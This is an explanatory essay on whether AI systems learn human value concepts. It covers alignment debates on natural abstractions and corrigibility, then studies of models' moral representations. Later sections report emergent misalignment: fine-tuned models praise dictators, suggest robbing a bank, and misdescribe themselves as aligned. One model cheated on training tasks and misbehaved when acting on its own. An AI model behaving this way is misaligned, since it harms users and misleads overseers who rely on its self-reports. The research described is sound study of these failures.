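People's answers can be unreliable too. The students who changed their minds about bookends would be no more consistent about frozen brains, and a machine that asks about whatever it is least sure of will keep asking people the questions they find hardest. If it treats every answer as firm evidence, it may become confident about something when the people it asked were guessing.

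Another approach is to replace a complicated value concept with a broader and simpler one. Suppose a machine has to cure cancer without important side effects. A drug that raises a thyroid hormone by 5 per cent may not matter, while one that raises serotonin by 5 per cent and changes the patient's mood probably does. Which side effects count as important depends on what people care about, so the concept may be hard to learn. "Any side effect at all" is easier to learn, and it includes all the important ones. The machine could try to keep all side effects small and let a doctor check the rest. The doctor would have far more to check, but would not have to rely on the machine to know which ones matter.

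### Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

The sugar machine represented the right quantity but predicted its behaviour wrongly. Yudkowsky also expects machines to lack some of our concepts entirely. Wentworth tried to identify where the two of them disagree in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024). He guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least where it matters. Wentworth thought Yudkowsky's pessimism would be justified if the hypothesis failed badly. In that case, a powerful machine with the goal of keeping "humans" around would have its own concept of them, and might replace us with something that fitted that concept and took fewer resources. He gave Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right about the hypothesis.

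Yudkowsky replied with a more limited claim. He would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons much like ours, because electrons are part of the world that it has to predict. He expected less agreement on concepts related to action, and least on *reflective* concepts, which depend on facts about the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand", a concept that a machine may lack if it never experiences effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. He regards both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective.

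Other readers tried to clarify which concepts are reflective. One offered "appealing" as a second example and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective concepts. Another disputed "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say a couple was never married while their neighbours say they were. That disagreement may show only that people weigh the criteria differently. A better argument that human values are reflective was that many of them concern our own states, such as pain and delight. By contrast, a robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of blue in the world needs to consider itself only if it is blue.

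The claim that a concept depends on human minds can mean that the concept is about them, or that only a mind like ours can apply it. The first doesn't imply the second. "Tasty to Nina" is about Nina's responses, but a machine with no sense of taste could learn to predict what she will enjoy. One reader thought he could learn what an alien species valued, or found easy to understand, without relying on the abilities he uses to examine his own mind. As with McDowell's outsider and cruelty, it may be enough to understand the responses without sharing them.

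Machines that work with people also have a reason to learn what people value. One commenter noted that students' mistakes in a mathematics problem are easier to predict for somebody who knows the right answer. Similarly, a machine may better predict people's half-successful attempts to say what they want if it can represent what they are trying to describe. Another commenter objected that what people say they value often differs from what they choose. The first replied that a good predictor would need to represent both, since what people believe about themselves influences what they do.

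Wentworth answered Yudkowsky at greater length about a year and a half after the original exchange. He agreed that a machine would not use "easy to understand" as we do when it thinks about its own work. But it might need "easy for a human to understand" to predict people, and engineers could use that concept as long as they didn't expect the machine to care about it. He also wanted the first powerful systems to do science and engineering, which he thought would require few reflective concepts. That seems optimistic for medicine, because a machine that designs a drug still has to distinguish a harmless change in hormones from a harmful one in mood.

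Wentworth had also begun to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. In a passage that *The Plan* quotes, Yudkowsky had suggested that it might have a simple core that would be the same even if aliens were building the machine. To find that core, he imagined an AI that knows it is prone to error asking how it would want an AI it was building to behave. Wentworth replied that this describes the behaviour reflectively, but the behaviour itself may have a simpler description. If so, corrigibility could be easier to learn than human values, and a machine that accepted correction would give people a chance to repair its other concepts.

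A machine that has the right concept may still not act on it. An actor can understand murder well enough to play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone, and a machine could likewise understand kindness without wanting to be kind. Yudkowsky also doubted that current training methods can reliably give a machine any goal its makers choose, and he guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this. Wentworth disagreed, because he doesn't expect those methods to do this either. He hopes researchers will find the concepts inside a machine and direct its planning towards the right one.

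### More than one natural concept of human values

Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, raised nearly the opposite worry, that there are too many natural abstractions of human values. Suppose a woman wants to stay healthy. A machine could describe her wish in terms of what she can do and how she feels, or in terms of the condition of her organs. Both descriptions are natural, and with present medicine they lead to much the same advice. If surgeons could one day replace her organs with better machinery, a machine using the first description might favour the operation, while one using the second would oppose it. Both are reasonable ways to understand "healthy", but at most one may match what she would want.

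*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers that some abstractions are more natural than others. An abstraction is more natural if more of the efficient ways of learning about the world lead to it, and if it is easier to pick out in an efficient description of the world. AI systems should then tend to use the most natural version. The author is unsure, but guesses that for human values this is a minimal model containing only what the different models have in common.

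A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, because if the values we would be happy for a machine to pursue are not the most natural concept, the machine will learn something else. Someone also asked in the comments what anyone could do with the minimal model. The reply was that a machine could safely optimise it, but nobody explained why.

The woman's operation suggests a reason for doubt. The two descriptions of health don't agree on anything about it, so the minimal model doesn't cover it. A machine would be free to operate on her if it treated uncovered cases as permitted, but not if it treated them as prohibited. The safety of the minimal model therefore depends on a rule for cases it doesn't cover, and the search for what is most natural doesn't supply one.

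### Extending a concept on purpose

Stuart Armstrong, who used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wants machines to expect and prepare for edge cases. Filan interviewed him about the idea in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Armstrong says that a model *splinters* when the features on which somebody based a goal stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to the new situation.

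Physics provides some encouraging examples. Relativity changed what physicists meant by energy, but the old concept had a clear successor. Temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists define using energy and entropy and the sensation of hot or cold that psychologists study. Armstrong accepts that physics may make the task look easier than it is.

Armstrong's example for machines is a set of pictures in which every smiling person has the word "happy" written across the image and every other person has "sad". A machine rewarded for "happy" pictures has no need to distinguish the smile from the word, so if it learns to change the words, it produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Armstrong and his colleagues published a test in which a machine must detect that the expression and the word no longer match, then propose a separate version of its goal for each. A person can then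 choose which version the machine should pursue.

The machine can't sensibly propose every version. If every training picture shows a handwritten zero above another zero, or a one above another one, people see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. But the upper left curve of a zero would also distinguish the pictures, as would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong's answer is to use new, unlabelled pictures to help identify which differences the machine should ask about. If many of them show a zero above a one, or the reverse, the upper and lower digits vary independently, so the machine should ask about those. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should ask about the halves.

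Armstrong is hopeful about a harder case, in which a machine learns from videos of happy people. The best-fitting hypothesis is that its makers want such videos, which would lead it to fill the universe with them. But "they want people to be happy" should also be fairly easy to find, since it fits the videos far better than hypotheses about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If engineers can rule out the first hypothesis, the next best may be close to what they meant. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he has not proved it. He has also found it easy to construct toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails.

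He doesn't think there is a true essence of human values for a machine to find, so no theory guarantees or rules out success. Facts also correct an extrapolated value concept less directly than a scientific one. Physicists could test for the ether and abandon the concept, and a machine that models the world as atoms might not need the concept "person". But it would still have to count something as a person in its goals, and measurement alone could not show that it had chosen correctly.

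One of Armstrong's favourite examples of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote those words did not intend that result, and many would have called it a mistake. We count it as a success partly because we inherited the extended concept, and people who inherited a worse one might be just as satisfied with it.

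## What trained models have learned of human categories and values

The machines in these arguments were mostly imaginary, but researchers can now examine real ones. A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text, and companies train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. For each word of input, the network computes a long list of numbers. We can treat this list as a position in a space like Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, except that nobody chose the dimensions.

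A model can have learned a value concept, such as cruelty, in three senses. It *represents* cruelty if its internal state differs reliably between cruel acts and other acts. It *applies* the concept as people do if it also classifies borderline acts as they do, which may mean giving divided answers where people disagree. It *acts on* the concept if an act's cruelty affects what the model does, such as whether it agrees to help. A model could pass a test for one of these and fail a test for another.

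### Birds, furniture and clothes

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories from the experiments of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. For each of more than 40 language models, a clustering program sorted the items by their positions in the model into as many groups as there were human categories. At the models' best layers, the groups scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories.

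Model size made little difference. BERT-large, which is small by current standards, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Two much older methods that learn only from which words appear near each other did almost as well as the modern models. The broad division between birds and furniture is therefore easy to recover from text.

The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close "robin" and "penguin" were to "bird" in each model, and compared this with people's ratings of how typical each bird was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and even BERT reached only 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched these ratings less well than the layer where words enter the network.

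These scores depend on where a model places the word "bird", which may be far from the middle of the words for particular birds because people use "bird" in different sentences from "robin". The scores also don't measure how well a model would rate robins and penguins as examples of birds if asked. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they couldn't test closed systems such as GPT-5 and Claude.

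They also conclude that models group things more efficiently than people do. Their measure of efficiency adds the information that a grouping carries to the spread of the items within each group. But they measured the spread in the models' own spaces, where the clustering program looks for groups with a small spread, so categories that people formed for other reasons would be unlikely to do better. When Zaslavsky and colleagues used a measure based on human vision, people's colour names were close to the best possible.

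### The missing oranges

People disagree about examples as well as boundaries, and models seem to reproduce only part of this variety. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one example from each of a set of categories, and compared their answers in 20 categories with the first answers American undergraduates gave in about 2004. At least one student had also given the model's answer in 92 per cent of cases, but the models mostly left out the students' second most common answers. For example, 14 per cent of the students said "orange" first when asked for a fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange".

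The procedures differed, since the students listed as many fruits as they could and each model gave one word. The students were also a narrow group, but a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers and widened the gap.

Engineers can make a model's answers more varied by raising its *temperature*, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tested this with word associations. At every temperature, every model's answers varied less than those of a sample of 100 people. Raising the temperature also generally made the answers less like people's.

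The way engineers score a model could make this worse for value concepts. Suppose 60 per cent of people think an act is harmful and 40 per cent think it isn't. A model that always outputs "harmful" will match a randomly chosen person's answer 60 per cent of the time. A model that reproduces the human split, outputting "harmful" 60 per cent of the time, will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. Engineers who reward agreement with individual raters therefore train the model to drop the minority's answer.

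The fruit and word-association experiments did not test contested moral cases, so they don't show that models flatten moral disagreement in the same way. A model may also represent a disagreement that its answers hide. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) used models' internal numbers to predict what proportions of people would call an event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. The same method could test whether a model represents how divided people are about an act, whichever answer it gives.

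### Where models put care and harm

Several recent studies of value concepts use moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into pairs of a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) measured how far 23 models separate five of these pairs by calculating the similarity between the average positions of each virtue and its vice. A similarity of 1 means the two lie in the same direction, and −1 means they lie in opposite directions.

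| Pair | Average similarity | Models that failed to separate the pair (similarity above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

Most models put care and harm on the same side, which is worrying, but they may still be able to tell them apart. Bandaging a child and hitting a child both involve children and injuries, and a shared subject can hide a smaller but consistent difference between two averages. The models' typicality ratings are harder to explain away. Even at the best layer, their correlation with people's judgements averaged 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.55 for any of the ten virtues and vices. The match was better for vices than for virtues.

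Researchers have also asked whether models represent morality as one thing or several. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral foundations correspond to separable directions inside the models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that six foundations share a component about 20 times as large as the one shared by a matched set of non-moral contrasts.

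Both can be true, just as north-east and north-west are different directions that each point partly north. It is less clear what the shared component represents. Betrayal and cruelty are upsetting as well as wrong, and the researchers hadn't yet tested contrasts that were emotional but not moral. A direction that tracked only unpleasantness might look much the same.

### Learning from similar acts

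A model may learn human values more easily if its measure of similarity between acts matches people's judgments. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of acts. People rated each act's morality from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the acts were. A simple learning program then repeatedly chose one act from a list of ten and received a score based on the human morality ratings. It used similarity to estimate the scores of acts it hadn't tried, so a low score for stealing sweets could make it less likely to choose stealing a bicycle.

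Wynn and colleagues ran the program with similarity judgements from 20 language models. The program had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the acts, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The more closely a model's similarity judgements matched people's, the better the program scored and the fewer acts it chose that people had rated below 50, both during learning and afterwards.

Their mathematical analysis predicts that one kind of mistake about similarity does more damage than another. Suppose the program knows the scores *y*₁ and *y*₂ of two acts, whose similarity is *p*, and that a new act has similarity *g* to each of them. In a simple case, it predicts that the new act's score will be

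*g*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*).

Suppose the known scores are −40 and −60, with 0 as neutral, and people would put *g* at 0.6 and *p* at 0.5. The prediction is then −40. A program that underestimates *g* by 0.3 predicts −20, an error of 20 that makes the new act look only half as bad. Underestimating *p* by the same amount gives −50, an error of 10. Errors in how the program relates new acts to old ones matter most, and results with real models were consistent with this.

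Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings of ten values, including honesty and fairness. Human-like similarity significantly helped the program with new acts for every value except difficulty. They suspect this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities. Yudkowsky had used "easy to understand" as an example of a concept that a machine might not share. This result fits his suggestion, but one exception is weak evidence for it.

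The link was much weaker when nine language models chose the acts themselves, with a correlation of only 0.1 between human-like similarity and average score. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement. The experiment also can't show how models handle contested acts, because the score for each value was an average over 20 American raters. An act that half of them rated 20 and half rated 80 would count the same as one that they all rated 50.

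### Bad code and bad behaviour

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can learn more about badness than its trainers intended. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (gave it a little further training) on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that models trained in this way begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

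Nadaf reports the effect in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. It largely disappeared when the same code appeared in the training examples as material for a security course. The model's behaviour therefore seems to have depended on what the flawed code implied about the person writing it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked the model trained on bad car advice for ideas, it first suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in models that had no safety training, and in models that learned only from rewards for wrong answers.

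One explanation is that models have a general direction for good and bad. Suppose a model's behaviour on each subject depends on one number for that subject and another that all subjects share. Training on bad code could lower either the number for code or the shared one. Lowering the shared one would make the model behave worse on every subject, including medical advice and politics.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives evidence that training favours the general change. Models could learn just the narrow task, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier post on the same work, describes adding a penalty for changes to a model's behaviour in other areas. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. Both solutions fit the training examples,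 so the tendency to learn the general one is an inductive bias, which experts surveyed beforehand did not predict.

Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic, called the result "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far" (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!*). He thought it suggested that good things, even secure code, were becoming linked in a "central preference vector". If so, training a model on good examples from one subject might improve its behaviour on many others. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment from their model, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well.

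The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, is more cautious. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* says the result is a good sign for relatively weak AI systems, but argues that the direction inside the model is probably not real goodness. It could instead represent things that usually, but not always, accompany goodness. A machine that pushed as far as it could in that direction might do no better than the one that recommended pure sugar.

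### Villains and sarcastic advisers

The changes inside the models look more like a change of character than movement along a line from good to bad. Wang and colleagues used a program that divided the network's activity into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. They then tested the most promising ones by strengthening or weakening them. The feature with the strongest effect usually responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

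Several of the other influential features responded to sarcasm, including parodies of bad advice. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, and those characters also behave badly on other subjects. Strengthening the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. This difference is hard to explain if the model has only one direction for badness.

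*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in several models. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became stronger, and those for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to good or bad behaviour.

Nadaf looked for the bad character before any bad training. Nadaf gave a version of Qwen, a family of openly available models, the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's activity between the two was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the activity of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model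 produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that the pattern can cause the behaviour, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which may be why the misalignment did not appear. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the security-course version in the model's answers. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after the insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8 per cent after the security-course version. All of these results come from one fairly small model.

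*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compares three copies of a smaller Qwen model, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. The study ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between words, by how much each contributed to the misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the top five to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports model, but only from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical one. The test used only nine questions. The copies also all started from the same network, so we can't tell whether unrelated models would rely on similar parts.

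Another possibility is that the training damages a model's ability to play any character well. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, using ratings from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 19 per cent of GPT-4o's ratings were a 0 or a 5. The figure was 73 per cent after training on insecure code and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Much of the change therefore came from fine-tuning itself, but insecure code made it considerably larger. Three other model families showed a similar pattern. A model that gives so few middling ratings has also lost much of its ability to mark a case as borderline.

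Costa and Vicente think that a shift towards a bad character and a general loss of subtlety could happen together. They also mention a study that challenges the idea of a general switch to an evil character, because harmful answers spread differently after fine-tuning than when a prompt told the model to be evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is uneven, and that a model's activity on a question before the bad training can help predict how well it will answer afterwards. A shared direction could still affect some questions more than others, but "good or bad" is too simple a description of what changes.

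### Knowing what harm is and doing it

These experiments give good evidence that models represent differences between good and bad behaviour. There is much less evidence that models apply value concepts to borderline cases as people do, because the typicality tests had weak results and most other experiments used clear cases. Changing a model's internal activity also changes its behaviour, but that doesn't mean a model that can recognise harm will avoid it.

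Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned another Qwen model separately on six kinds of bad data. They gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet with ten attempts at each question, the insecure code version gave at least one harmful answer to 65 per cent of the questions, the security advice version to 97 per cent and the legal advice version to 92 per cent.

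The researchers also showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The version trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent when it was harmful. It must have detected some difference between harmful and harmless answers to do this, yet it went on producing harmful ones. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to predict its behaviour.

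A model's behaviour in conversation may not be enough to tell what values it has learned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-like exchanges, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it had to act for itself. The researchers could prevent the wider misalignment by giving the model documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general. How far the misalignment spread seems to have depended on whether the model drew the boundary of bad behaviour to include cheating on a task.
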